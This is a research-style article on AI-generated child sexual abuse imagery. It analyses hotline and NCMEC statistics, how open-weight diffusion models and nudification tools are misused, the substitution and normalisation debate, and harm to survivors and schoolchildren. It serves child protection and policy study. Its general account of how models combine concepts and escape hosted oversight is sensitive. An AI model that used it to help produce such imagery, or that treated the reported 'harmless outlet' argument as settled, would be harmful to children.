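# AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery: evidence of harm, detection and law

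## What synthetic abuse imagery is

Synthetic child sexual abuse material consists of images and videos, made or altered with a generative model, that show the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. A generative model is a program that learns from many examples and produces new pictures, video or text resembling them. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British body that takes reports of abuse imagery and has it removed, first saw such pictures in the spring of 2023 (IWF, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse*, 2026). Some depict children who do not exist, while others depict real children, including children whose abuse had already been filmed.

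People disagree about whether this imagery endangers children or protects them. According to the substitution argument, someone who would otherwise seek out real abuse material, or abuse a child, may use synthetic imagery instead. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) discusses a version that the philosophers Moen and Sterri put forward in 2018, before today's models existed. They argued that making and viewing the material may not be harmful in itself if it involves no real child, and that such an outlet might prevent some real offences. According to the opposing normalisation argument, viewing such imagery makes abuse seem acceptable and so more likely.

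Ó Ciardha and colleagues report that outright defenders of substitution are rare in peer-reviewed journals, but that versions of the argument circulate in popular science writing, in online forums and, anecdotally, inside technology companies, where some staff give pictures of fictional minors a lower priority. They think the claim of harmlessness is extraordinary and ask for extraordinary evidence, though they leave room for research into some carefully controlled material, distinct from what now circulates, that might help particular people live without offending. Kerry Smith, the IWF's chief executive, is blunter, denying in the foreword to *Harm without limits* (2026) that the imagery is "a diversion from other forms of abuse imagery or contact abuse" (the sexual abuse of a child in person). Smith leads a child protection body, and Portnoff works for another, the American organisation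 Thorn, though she wrote the paper in a personal capacity. Both know the material far better than the philosophers did, but they are hardly neutral about it.

### Terms

Older statutes and treaties use the term "child pornography", but police forces and child protection bodies have largely replaced it with child sexual abuse material (CSAM). ECPAT, an international network against the sexual exploitation of children, drew up its *Terminology Guidelines* (2025) with more than 40 organisations. The guidelines explain that "pornography" suggests consenting adults and legitimate entertainment, whereas a child cannot consent. They use CSAM for material that depicts acts of sexual abuse or focuses on a child's genitals. A wider term, child sexual exploitation material, also covers pictures that sexualise a child without showing abuse, such as a family snapshot reposted on a pornographic site. The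 guidelines also advise against calling computer-generated material "virtual", because the word makes it sound unreal.

*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026), a study by computer scientists, legal scholars and a Bavarian prosecutor, distinguishes authentic recordings, realistic images, and drawings and cartoons. German law criminalizes only some acts involving cartoons, while lawmakers generally put realistic images and those that look fully photographic in one class. The current dispute is mostly about that realistic class.

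### Three kinds of image

Synthetic CSAM comes in three kinds, and courts and researchers have reason to handle each differently.

A wholly synthetic image depicts no identifiable real child. Only this kind fits the substitution argument, which starts from the premise that the material involves no real child. But "wholly" describes the picture, not how the model became able to make it. The IWF notes in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* that such imagery often draws on real children's faces or bodies, in some cases only through the model's training data. The two sides disagree, among other things, about whether that link is enough to make a real child a victim.

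An altered image starts from a picture of a real child, often a harmless one, such as a photograph the child posted on social media or one that a stranger took in a public place. American courts call the result "morphed", a word that ECPAT traces to the 1990s and to "metamorphosis". Before the software existed, offenders joined photographs by hand. An altered image can be made without anyone touching the child, but people who know the child can recognise the face.

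New images of known victims are made from recordings of real abuse. Offenders use a model to alter the recordings or to produce further images of the same child, who may have been safe for years. *Generative AI (GAI)*, a page by NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child exploitation, calls this revictimisation. Sometimes only analysts who have spent their careers with the original recordings can tell that a new image is false, because, according to IWF, they know the children and know that the event never took place.

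These kinds of imagery can overlap. Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that editing tools can blend camera-taken and generated material in one file, which makes it hard to tell where a picture came from or whether a child in it needs help. Some researchers prefer just two categories, generated and manipulated, but that groups a schoolchild's altered portrait with a survivor's altered abuse record, even though the two children have suffered different harms.

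For lawyers, the important distinction is between wholly synthetic images and those that involve a real child. American courts allow the government to ban CSAM because making it harms a child. Pfefferkorn (2024), in the legal analysis *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, concludes that prosecutors may therefore pursue cases over images of identifiable children, and probably over images from models trained on real abuse imagery, but that other wholly synthetic images are likely to be protected speech unless they are obscene. Sexual material is obscene if it meets all three parts of a test the Supreme Court set in 1973. The Council of Europe's convention on child sexual abuse similarly lets member states exempt pictures of a non-existent child from their bans on production and possession. The distinction also affects how researchers study harm. They can ask children whose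 faces appear in altered images how the images affected them, but for wholly synthetic images they have to look at what viewers go on to do or at the work the images create for police.

### The technology and the reporting bodies

Most *generative models* for pictures are now diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of many steps until it has a picture that matches the user's written request, or prompt. It can do this because it has learned which shapes, colours and textures go with which words. An older design, the generative adversarial network, pairs a program that makes pictures with another that classifies pictures as real or generated. Ó Ciardha and colleagues report that people still use it for swapping faces. Both designs produce new pictures, and the scenes in them need never have happened.

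A model's *training data* is the text and images it learns from. Developers collect billions of captioned images from the internet, far more than staff could look through. The collection may contain CSAM, as a researcher found when he traced links to it in one widely used set of five billion images. Deleting every abuse image may not remove the risk, because a model that has learned what children look like from innocent pictures and what sex looks like from adult pornography may be able to combine the two.

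A finished model is a set of files holding numbers called weights. The developer can keep the files on its own computers and let customers use the model over the internet, or it can publish them. A model whose files anyone can download, run and modify is an *open-weight model*. Researchers and small companies benefit greatly from such releases, which is why the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues in *Beyond the binary* against treating the choice as simply open or closed. The think tank accepts that nobody can contain a model after its release.

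When a company hosts a model, every request and image passes through its machines, so it can refuse the request, keep a record, close the account or notify the authorities. It sees neither the requests nor the images when people run the model on their own computers, and it cannot recall their copies. Pfefferkorn notes that people kept using early versions of image models after the developers released later ones with more controls. According to NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, American reporting rules have the same gap because they depend on companies finding material on their own servers.

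A *nudification tool* is a service that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. It requires no skill, and when the photograph shows a child, the result is an altered image. NAAG describes a lawsuit that a 16-year-old girl filed in a New Jersey federal court in late 2025. She alleges that classmates used such a service on pictures she had posted at 14, that its operators charged extra for more explicit output, and that they had no safeguards to keep users from making CSAM. NAAG's account does not include the operators' side of the case.

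*Hotlines* take reports of suspected CSAM from the public, assess them against the law and have the material removed. The IWF, which does this in Britain, has legal permission to view, assess and keep imagery that would be a crime for almost anyone else to hold, so much of what outsiders know about synthetic CSAM comes from its analysts. Hotlines in different countries cooperate through INHOPE, a network with 50 members on six continents.

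The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) has run the *CyberTipline*, the central US system for reporting suspected CSAM, since 1998. American companies that become aware of suspected CSAM on their services must report it there, and since 2024 they must also report the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking. Members of the public can report as well. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, staff label the files, identify cases where a child may be in immediate danger and pass reports to the police force best placed to act. Because the companies have customers around the world, 77 per cent of the 2025 reports concerned users outside the United States, and NCMEC has police contacts in 170 countries and territories. Companies can choose whether to search for more CSAM using NCMEC's list of known images.

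### From computer graphics to realistic video

The US Congress legislated against computer-made child sexual abuse imagery in 1996, fearing that computers could create realistic images of children who did not exist. For a long time, computers could not do this convincingly. Pfefferkorn suggests that the later version of the ban went untested in court because the imagery was not very realistic.

The system for finding CSAM grew up around old pictures. The same recordings circulated for years, some dating from the film cameras of the 1970s and 1980s, so companies could catch most of the traffic by recognising copies. In *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM*, an episode of the podcast Moderated Content, David Thiel, a technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, said this changed around 2022, when developers began to publish image models that people could modify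 cheaply and run at home. His host Alex Stamos added that far more people had always consumed this material than produced it, and that a large share of the consumers could now become producers.

The imagery then quickly became more realistic. In early 2024, Thiel said that child safety groups and police still found only a fairly low percentage of it impossible to tell from photographs. Two years later, the IWF described the imagery it saw as "often indistinguishable" from photographic abuse imagery. These judgements come from different people looking at different material, so they indicate the direction of the trend but do not measure it exactly. Realistic full-motion video, previously a novelty, also became commonplace. The IWF recorded 13 synthetic abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025.

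### Routes to harm and points of intervention

Ó Ciardha and colleagues list seven ways the imagery causes or might cause harm, and ECPAT gives a shorter, overlapping list. The items on both lists can be grouped into four routes to harm.

One kind of harm is to the child depicted, who may suffer humiliation, fear or renewed trauma, whether the maker is a stranger, a relative or a classmate. This harm requires a real child, so it can arise from altered images and new images of known victims. Wholly synthetic images can cause it only through the use of real children's images in the training data.

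Offenders can also use synthetic imagery for extortion and grooming. They can threaten to spread a fake picture of a child unless the child sends money or real sexual images, or show a child synthetic imagery to make abuse seem normal.

A third route to harm is through what viewers do after seeing the material. The normalisation argument is that it leads them to do something worse than they otherwise would have, while the substitution argument is that it keeps them from doing so. Each could be true of different people, in which case the overall effect depends on how many there are of each. Trade in the imagery belongs here too, since paying customers may sustain a market for abuse material generally.

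The last route to harm is the extra burden on police. If officers cannot tell an invented child from a real one, they may spend weeks searching for a child who does not exist, or set aside a picture of a real one. Realistic wholly synthetic images have this effect even if they never change any viewer's behaviour.

Society can intervene at several points between the development of a model and the sharing of an image. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues divide the sequence into development, publication, an optional download, the user's request, the generated image and whatever the user does with it afterwards. Developers can clean the training data first. This shapes the model itself, so it is the precaution most likely to matter once the model's files are public. Companies that host a model can refuse requests, check the output and report users. Platforms can detect images that people upload or share,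 either by hash matching, which compares a short digital fingerprint of a file with a list of known ones, or with a classifier, a model that scores how likely a previously unseen image is to be CSAM.

Criminal law can apply at every stage, including on a private computer that no company can monitor, but usually only after the image exists. The user who makes the imagery is the obvious defendant. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that under German law, the individuals responsible for a model may also be liable for assisting the crime if prosecutors can prove intent.

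## What hotlines and reporting centres have counted

Almost every figure quoted about synthetic CSAM comes from the IWF or NCMEC, which count different things. The IWF counts images and videos that a staff member has viewed and judged criminal. NCMEC counts reports, most of them from companies, and can include a report in its AI total even if nobody there has judged any file in it to be synthetic. For 2025, the IWF counted 8,029 images and videos, and NCMEC counted 1.5 million reports. Most of the reports in NCMEC's total are not about AI-generated imagery, and neither number is an estimate of how much of this imagery exists.

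### How the IWF decides what to count

The IWF receives reports from the public, companies, police forces and other hotlines. Children in the UK can report pictures of themselves through Report Remove, and IWF analysts file reports on what they find in their own searches. Most reports concern a single web address, which may hold one image or thousands, according to the IWF's *Reports analysis*.

According to the IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards*, an analyst first checks whether a report contains or leads to material that is criminal under British law. If it does, and the IWF acts to have the material removed, the report is counted as "actioned". In 2025 staff assessed 451,210 reports and confirmed 311,610 (the IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* (2026)). A separate team of 14 assessors then gives each file a grade from the sentencing guidelines, from Category A, the most severe,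 to Category C. They also record the age and sex of each child in a still image, but they record only the grade for a video, because watching videos is harder on staff. The system then gives the file a hash, so that nobody has to assess an identical copy again. The IWF therefore counts distinct files, and versions of a picture that differ even slightly are separate items, although a person with a generative model can easily make a hundred of them.

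British law treats an AI image that looks like a photograph as a photograph. AI images that look like drawings or cartoons fall under a different statute, and the IWF lists them separately as "prohibited" material. The headline figures cover only the realistic images.

The hardest step is deciding whether a file came from an AI model. *Infinite violations*, a Euronews article by Desmarais (2026), reports that analysts apply the AI label if they see obvious mistakes in the picture, if the victim tells them it is fake, or if the creator has left information about how AI was used. The IWF described a narrower rule in 2024, under which analysts applied the label only if a file's source or metadata, the technical information stored with it, pointed to AI. It conceded that its staff had probably recorded some AI files as real. That error must grow as the models improve. Analysts used to say that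 a polished look gave synthetic pictures away, but the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that this sign stopped working in 2025, when many of the pictures were as grainy and badly lit as ordinary snapshots. Analysts could also make the opposite error if someone passes off a real recording as AI, but the IWF worries mainly about undercounting.

### The IWF's figures since 2023

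In 2023, the first year of counting, the IWF actioned 51 reports containing criminal AI imagery, 42 of them with realistic images. It noted AI content in another 228 reports. The annual figures exclude a study of one dark web forum that the IWF published that autumn. In one month, analysts examined 11,108 AI images from the forum and found that 2,978 broke British law, including 2,562 realistic enough for the law to treat as photographs (the IWF's *‘Worst nightmares’ come true*).

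The next two years allow a closer comparison.

| Realistic AI imagery, IWF | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing it | 193 | 491 | up 154% |
| Images and videos together | 7,063 | 8,029 | up 14% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | up about 265-fold |
| Still images | about 7,050 | 4,586 | down about 35% |

The 2024 figure for stills is the total minus the 13 videos. In January 2026 the IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reported a 26,362 per cent rise in videos, and in March its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reported a 14 per cent rise in the total. Both figures are correct, but stills fell by about a third, so the whole of the 14 per cent rise came from video.

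Growth from a base of only 13 videos will look large, and the IWF only began reviewing videos in 2023. According to the IWF's *Analysis of Video Severity*, staff reviewed more video in 2025 than before, which accounts for some of the rise in criminal videos of every kind. That rise was 50 per cent, so extra reviewing can explain only a small part of the 265-fold increase in AI-generated videos. Developers released several open-weight video models in 2025, and the IWF suggests that people who had been making stills moved to video, though this is its analysts' impression and not something it records. The number of stills may also have fallen because analysts came across fewer large collections, or because more of the pictures passed as photographs.

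Stills rose again in the first half of 2026, when the IWF assessed 6,310 criminal AI images, 40 per cent more than in the whole of 2025, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026), a bdnews24 report. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the 2025 baseline as 4,512, slightly below the 4,586 in the IWF's annual data. These figures cover only stills, so the 6,310 is not comparable with the 8,029 images and videos counted in 2025. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year will end with about 12,600 stills, nearly twice the 2024 figure.

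AI imagery remains a small part of what the IWF handles, but its share depends on whether one counts reports or files. In 2025, 491 confirmed reports contained it, about 0.16 per cent of the total, whether that total is the 312,030 that the IWF announced in January or the 311,610 in its annual report. The share in 2024 was about 0.07 per cent, based on the 291,273 actioned reports given in INHOPE's *IWF Annual Data & Insights Report reveals record level*. Counted by file, AI accounted for 1 per cent of the criminal still images in 2025 and, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*, for 3,443 of 63,682 criminal videos, or more than 5 per cent. The share of reports is so low partly because the AI reports held about 16 criminal files each.

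### Severity, sex and age

In 2025 the IWF placed 65 per cent of the AI videos in Category A, against 43 per cent of the other criminal videos. It takes this as evidence that offenders use AI to make more extreme material. The share was higher in the first six months, when 1,006 of the 1,286 AI videos found (78 per cent) were in Category A, according to The Japan Times. If the IWF did not later revise those figures, about 57 per cent of the AI videos from the second half of the year were in Category A, which is much closer to the share for other criminal videos but still above it.

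The 43 per cent is a less reliable benchmark than it looks. The 8,029 AI items came from the 491 reports, whereas much of the IWF's other material comes from the Child Abuse Image Database, which holds imagery collected by British police. IWF staff assessed more than 600,000 files from it in 2025. The IWF's *Severity of Images* explains that some sets from the database are so large that they can shift the overall figures, and the share of all criminal still images in Category C rose from 29 to 50 per cent in one year. The comparison is therefore between AI items found on the web and a mixture of web finds and police seizures that changes from year to year.

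Even so, the pattern probably reflects something real. It appears in stills as well as videos: in 2025, 23 per cent of AI stills were in Category A, against 15 per cent of the others. AI stills were also more often in Category C (64 per cent against 50), so few were in Category B. More extreme material is unsurprising, because users of AI tools are not limited to what a camera has recorded. But the grades describe what makers chose to produce, not what viewers do afterwards, so the pattern is consistent with both the substitution and normalisation arguments.

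In the IWF's 2025 data on stills, girls appeared in 97 per cent of AI images and 77 per cent of other images. Pandey gives 98 per cent for AI images in the first half of 2026, among those for which analysts recorded age and sex. The children in AI images also look younger. The largest group, 44 per cent, appeared to be 7 to 10 years old, whereas the largest group in other imagery is 11 to 13. Depictions of children aged 3 to 6 grew fastest. The younger ages might reflect what offenders want or, as the IWF suggests, generators may have trouble with signs of early puberty and so produce younger children more readily. IWF analysts still see makers requesting and producing images of children of all ages.

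None of these percentages is a share of children, because some makers generate large sets of images showing the same child, and one face can account for hundreds of entries.

### NCMEC's 1.5 million

Companies send nearly all reports to NCMEC's CyberTipline (21.2 million of 21.3 million in 2025). A report may contain images, chat logs, details of the user and a possible location, or very little. Since October 2023, companies have also been able to mark a file as AI-generated on the reporting form. NCMEC adds a report to its AI total when it sees a "nexus" with generative AI. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), this covers files that staff have labelled as AI-generated, as well as other files, chats and activity in which AI was connected with the exploitation in some way. Staff labelled about 14.6 million files in 2025, but companies sent 61.8 million that year, and a report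 can enter the AI total based on what the company wrote.

On this basis NCMEC counted 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after finding suspected CSAM in data collected for training models, rather than in images a model had produced. These reports contained no usable information about an offender or a victim. Most of the 2025 total, the best-known statistic on the subject, is therefore almost no help in estimating how much synthetic CSAM people are making.

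By August 2026 NCMEC had changed the 2025 figure on its generative AI page from 1.5 million to "more than 400,000". Both figures are minimums, since NCMEC writes "more than" before each.

| What the 2025 reports concerned | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's reports on training data | 1,100,000 | left out |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | 12,000 | 12,000 |
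| Users generating or possessing synthetic CSAM | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Users applying AI to a CSAM file, with no text prompt in the report | 145,000 | 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to tell what kind | 133,000 | 200,000 |
| Total that NCMEC gives | 1,500,000 | 400,000 |

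In the first version, the rows without Amazon's reports add up to 330,000, which is 70,000 short of the 400,000 left after subtracting Amazon's 1.1 million from the 1.5 million total. Rounding explains only a little of this gap. In the later version, the rows add up to 397,000, which fits the total, and only the last row changed. The most likely explanation is that NCMEC had not categorised about 70,000 reports and then moved them into the group with too little information. NCMEC cannot tell how AI was involved in half of the 400,000 reports.

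NAAG cites another figure, more than 182,000 reports that it calls "actionable". This is the sum of 7,000 reports for generating or possessing, 30,000 for attempted generation and 145,000 for applying AI to a CSAM file. NCMEC describes the 182,000 as reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" synthetic CSAM. That may overstate what they show, because about four-fifths come from the 145,000 row, which NCMEC has defined in two ways. In March it wrote that these users had altered or manipulated CSAM files, but its page on generative AI says they used AI "to engage or alter" a file. The looser wording could include someone who only uploaded an existing abuse image to a chatbot. Companies do report such uploads. NAAG quotes Google as having reported to NCMEC more than 600 instances in 2024 of users putting known CSAM into its AI products. Those uploads were serious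 crimes, but they need not have produced any new images.

That leaves 7,000 reports in which NCMEC could say that a user had generated or possessed synthetic CSAM. They make up less than 0.5 per cent of the 1.5 million and less than 2 per cent of the 400,000. The true number is surely higher, since some of the 200,000 unclear reports and some of the 30,000 attempts must also belong in this group. The case for alarm should start from thousands or tens of thousands of reports, not 1.5 million.

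NCMEC's count of files is a better guide than its count of reports. Between January 2023 and December 2025 its staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that sent the files had marked only about 11,000. NCMEC concludes that it identifies AI material at a much higher rate than the companies do. Companies had no option to mark a file as AI-generated for most of 2023, but that can hardly explain a fourteenfold difference. NCMEC's total is also about ten times the 15,000 AI images and videos that the IWF assessed in 2024 and 2025. A larger total is expected, because companies can search accounts and private uploads that IWF analysts never see. NCMEC's labels depend on human judgement, though, and its staff have the same difficulty with realistic pictures as the IWF's.

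The yearly totals also depend heavily on a few companies. Just over 300 companies sent reports in 2025, and five of them sent more than three-quarters of the total. When one large developer starts scanning, the national figure jumps even if offending has not changed. OpenAI, for instance, sent about 80 times as many reports in part of 2025 as in the same months of 2024.

NCMEC named Amazon AI Services and X.AI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, among the companies whose 2025 reports mostly lacked the information needed to work out where an offence took place. In the early months of 2026 it saw significant improvements in reports from both. Better reports will help the police but may make the statistics harder to interpret. If Amazon's reports become usable and NCMEC counts them again, the 2026 total could rise above 400,000 even if offending does not change.

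### INHOPE and other national hotlines

INHOPE, the international network of hotlines, repeats the IWF's figures in its news item on AI imagery in 2024 rather than giving a world total. The IWF counted 245 reports, of which 193 involved realistic material, and 7,644 images and videos, including drawings and cartoons.

Adding up national totals would not produce a world figure either, because several hotlines can count the same file and each judges files against its own country's law. The IWF points out that AI-generated abuse imagery is not illegal in every member state of the European Union, so an image that a British analyst records as criminal may be classed as lawful, or not counted at all, in another European country. The IWF's total is more inclusive in one respect because even cartoons are illegal in Britain, though the IWF counts them separately. It recorded 581 cartoon items in 2024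 and 82 in 2025, and it is hard to say whether makers have abandoned the style or analysts came across less of it.

### How far the counts reach

The best-supported finding is that the numbers are growing, because sources that depend on different people all show it. Web addresses with realistic AI imagery, files that NCMEC staff label and reports that children send in themselves have all increased, but no single estimate of the growth rate is very reliable.

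These counts are much weaker evidence of the total amount. The IWF warns readers not to take its findings as "a measure of global prevalence". Its analysts cannot go past paywalls or into encrypted spaces, and Desmarais reports that the IWF calls the result "a partial view" and believes the real volume is significantly greater. Images that someone makes at home and never shares reach neither body. NAAG cites an estimate that Grok produced about 23,000 sexualised images of children in eleven days, nearly three times what the IWF found anywhere in 2025. The comparison gives only a rough idea of the shortfall, because the estimate uses a different method and a different legal threshold.

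Staffing also limits how much the IWF can count. It has 17 analysts who search the web and answer reports, and assessors look at every image they grade. If the supply of synthetic imagery increased tenfold next year, the IWF could not keep up without more staff or much more help from software.

Counts of files do not show how many children the imagery has harmed. A thousand images may show one child or nobody real, while a single altered photograph passed around a school may do lasting damage without ever reaching a hotline. The closest figures come from children's own reports. Since 2025, children who use Report Remove have been able to say they think a picture of them is fake. According to the IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026), 397 reports in 2025 included at least one such picture, about a fifth of that year's submissions, as did 420 in the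 first six months of 2026. Analysts confirmed criminal imagery in 221 of the 2025 reports and 268 of the 2026 ones. "Fake" here includes editing without AI, and the label rests on the child's own belief. The option was also new in 2025, so some of the rise may come from children getting used to it. The figures also leave out many children, because the service reaches only those in Britain who know that a picture exists and are willing to show it to a stranger.

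NCMEC knows of more than 275 direct victims of synthetic CSAM who were identified in 2024 and 2025. That number is tiny compared with 1.5 million reports and is certainly an undercount. According to NCMEC, the offender in many of those cases was someone in the child's life who had direct access to them.

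## Harm to depicted children, extortion and grooming

Synthetic imagery can hurt a real child when someone makes a sexual picture of that child, uses such a picture as a threat, or shows the child such pictures to make abuse look normal. Survivors and teenagers have described what it is like to be depicted, and several surveys have tried to count those affected. Child protection bodies have documented extortion with fake images but cannot say how often it happens. There are many warnings about the use of synthetic images in grooming, but very few cases in which anyone has shown that the images were synthetic.

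### Survivors of recorded abuse

One survivor, whom the IWF calls Olivia, was abused between the ages of three and eight by someone she trusted, who photographed the abuse. She is now in her twenties, and the pictures still circulate. Offenders have trained models on them and shared the models, so strangers can keep producing new images of her as a child. An IWF analyst reports that some of the generated images of one known victim are more severe than the real ones.

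Another survivor, using the name Megan, told The Guardian in 2024, more than a decade after her abuse, that she feared people would use AI to invent further scenes of it. She also feared that altered images might make the abuse look harmless, or as if she had enjoyed it. Misrepresenting the abuse in this way is a different harm from circulating a real recording, which at least shows what the abuser did.

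The best figures on how circulation affects survivors predate today's models. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, cited by the IWF, nearly 70 per cent of survivors constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen the images, and 30 per cent said this had already happened. Two-thirds named the continued circulation of the images as a central source of their trauma. It is reasonable to expect AI-generated images of survivors to feed the same fear, since each can bring new viewers. But the survey was about real recordings, so it does not measure how much synthetic images add to survivors' existing trauma.

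The Canadian answers suggest that an image can harm a survivor who never learns of it. The survivors were afraid because they knew that images were out there and that anyone they met might have seen them, even if they didn't know of any particular picture or viewer. A model that can produce more of these images makes that worse.

This kind of harm predates AI. The IWF presents Mara Wilson, a former child actor, as a victim of AI-generated imagery, but the title of her January 2026 article in The Guardian ends "AI is putting others through my nightmare", which suggests that people had misused her pictures earlier. AI has widened the range of children at risk, who need not be famous. Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) explains that older forgeries were mostly crude and that a realistic one took time and skill. In 2024 a British court convicted Hugh Nelson, who had turned everyday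 photographs of real children into abuse imagery, selling some of it and giving some away.

### Fake nudes in schools

Many of the depicted children attend the same school as the person who made the image. In Spain in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims, and 11 boys had made or shared the images. In Romania, one pupil did the same to 11 classmates. South Korea's 2024 crisis was far larger. Coordinated groups made and shared thousands of fakes of people from more than 200 schools and universities and from the military, and more than 80 per cent of those arrested were teenagers.

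Cases like these prove that it happens, but they don't show that it is common. American newspapers have reported incidents from New Jersey to California since 2023, but Pfefferkorn (2025) notes in *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that the reported number is tiny for a country with over 54 million schoolchildren. Researchers have asked young people directly to get a better estimate of the rate.

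In autumn 2024 Thorn asked 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 whether, as far as they knew, anyone had ever made deepfake nudes of them. It asked a new sample the same question a year later for *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026). UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) gives results from a study with ECPAT and INTERPOL in 11 countries. UNICEF did not include the exact wording of the question when it announced the results.

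| Survey | Who answered | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn, September to October 2024 | 724 Americans aged 13 to 17, within the larger sample | Fake nudes of the respondent, ever | 6% |
| Thorn, November to December 2025 | 657 Americans aged 13 to 17 | Fake nudes of the respondent, ever | 4% |
| UNICEF, announced February 2026 | About 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each of 11 countries | Images of the child turned into sexual deepfakes, past year | 1 in 25 in some countries |

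The drop from 6 to 4 per cent may be due to chance, given the sample sizes. Both Thorn samples came from opt-in online panels, with minors recruited through their parents, so children from restrictive or unsafe homes are probably under-represented. Children also cannot report a picture they do not know about. Both problems lower the figure, but careless answers can inflate it. If only one teenager in a hundred had really been a target, a handful of wrong answers could double the rate. Thorn screens for bots and inattentive respondents, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

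The survey results should also be treated with caution because they conflict with other evidence about boys and girls. In both surveys boys reported being targets more often than girls, and in 2024 the rate was 10 per cent among boys of 13 and 14 against 4 per cent among girls. Yet most victims in the school cases are girls, as are nearly all the children in synthetic stills in the hotline data. Among the small group of 24 young people who told Thorn they had made fake nudes, 74 per cent had depicted females. Boys may receive more fakes from blackmailers, make more of them of each other as jokes, or answer such questions less seriously. The 10 per cent comes from about 15 boys, and Thorn asks for more research before anyone relies on it.

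UNICEF's samples are better because it used household surveys designed to represent each country. Its headline figure of at least 1.2 million children whose images were manipulated in the past year is a projection, although its statement loosely says that these children "disclosed" the manipulation. About 11,000 children answered the surveys, and UNICEF multiplied the national rates by the number of children online in each country. Where the rate was 1 in 25, about 40 children in the sample had said yes. The projection is legitimate, but it depends heavily on what those children understood by the question.

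Survey figures are higher when respondents are asked about other people. In Thorn's 2024 survey, 13 per cent knew someone who had been targeted while under 18. UK Safer Internet Centre research cited by the IWF found that 12 per cent of 13- to 17-year-olds had seen people their age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of others. These figures are not victimisation rates, because everyone in a school may know about the same victim.

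Stanford researchers interviewed 52 people between June 2024 and February 2025. They included nine staff of non-governmental organisations, eight people at online platforms, eight groups that train schools in online safety and six current or former police officers, but only two victims, one victim's parent and one teacher. No school leader agreed to take part. The researchers also obtained records about incidents at five schools in four districts. Pfefferkorn reports that there was no consensus among respondents on how common the problem was. Some had hardly heard of it, while others thought it widespread. Platform staff believed there was little AI-generated abuse imagery on their services, according to Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*.

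This is hard to reconcile with the surveys. If 4 per cent of teenagers have been targets, a school with 1,000 of them has about 40. In Thorn's 2024 survey, about a third of the teenage victims said they had reported the person to their school, which would mean a dozen or so reports to that school over a few years. Trainers who visit schools would surely have noticed. So either the surveys overestimate the problem, or many of the makers have no connection to the victim's school, or schools keep these incidents very quiet. Pfefferkorn thinks schools may well handle them internally. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a survey in which 56 per cent of law enforcement professionals had come across nudification tools used on minors, but one case was enough to answer yes. A reasonable estimate of the share of US teenagers targeted is somewhere between well under 1 per cent and about 5 per cent.

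The evidence that victims are harmed is stronger than the evidence of how often this happens. One American girl, whose classmates made such pictures of her when she was 14, said that a fake carries "the same shame and the same guilt" as a real photograph. In Thorn's 2024 survey, 84 per cent of respondents thought that deepfake nudes harm the person shown. Asked why, they most often mentioned the emotional effect (31 per cent), damage to reputation (30 per cent) and people believing the pictures are real (25 per cent). Most of these respondents were onlookers, so the 84 per cent measures opinion, not injury. Still, onlookers' opinion of what a fake does to someone's standing is part of what the victim has to live with.

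About 9 per cent of respondents saw no harm, most often because the picture is fake. One 16-year-old girl said the panic ends once everyone knows that, but a 15-year-old replied that the person depicted has no way to prove it. Among those who saw no harm or thought it depended on the situation, 40 per cent said they would be more likely to see harm if viewers believed the picture was real. As the images improve, viewers more often mistake them for real ones.

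AI-generated sexual imagery also harms girls who have never been targets. The Children's Commissioner for England reported that girls were posting less online to protect themselves, and compared this to girls not walking home alone at night. In UK Safer Internet Centre research from 2026, 60 per cent of young people worried that someone might use AI to make inappropriate pictures of them.

Victims often tell fewer people than they might have expected to. Of the 82 people in Thorn's 2024 survey who knew of a fake nude of themselves, 34 per cent had told a parent or another trusted relative and 21 per cent had gone to the police. Among the other respondents, 62 per cent thought they would tell a relative and 53 per cent thought they would go to the police. About one victim in six had sought no help. The sample is small, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that schools and parents should not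 wait for a child to come to them.

When a school does find out, it often responds badly, which adds to the victim's trauma. Pfefferkorn describes staff who were slow to act on a tip, focused on punishing the maker and neglected the victim, or failed to notify the authorities. Some of this comes from unclear law. Most American states require teachers to report suspected sexual abuse, which includes using a child to produce CSAM. But schools do not know whether this duty applies when a classmate has altered a child's photograph, because the child took no part in making the image.

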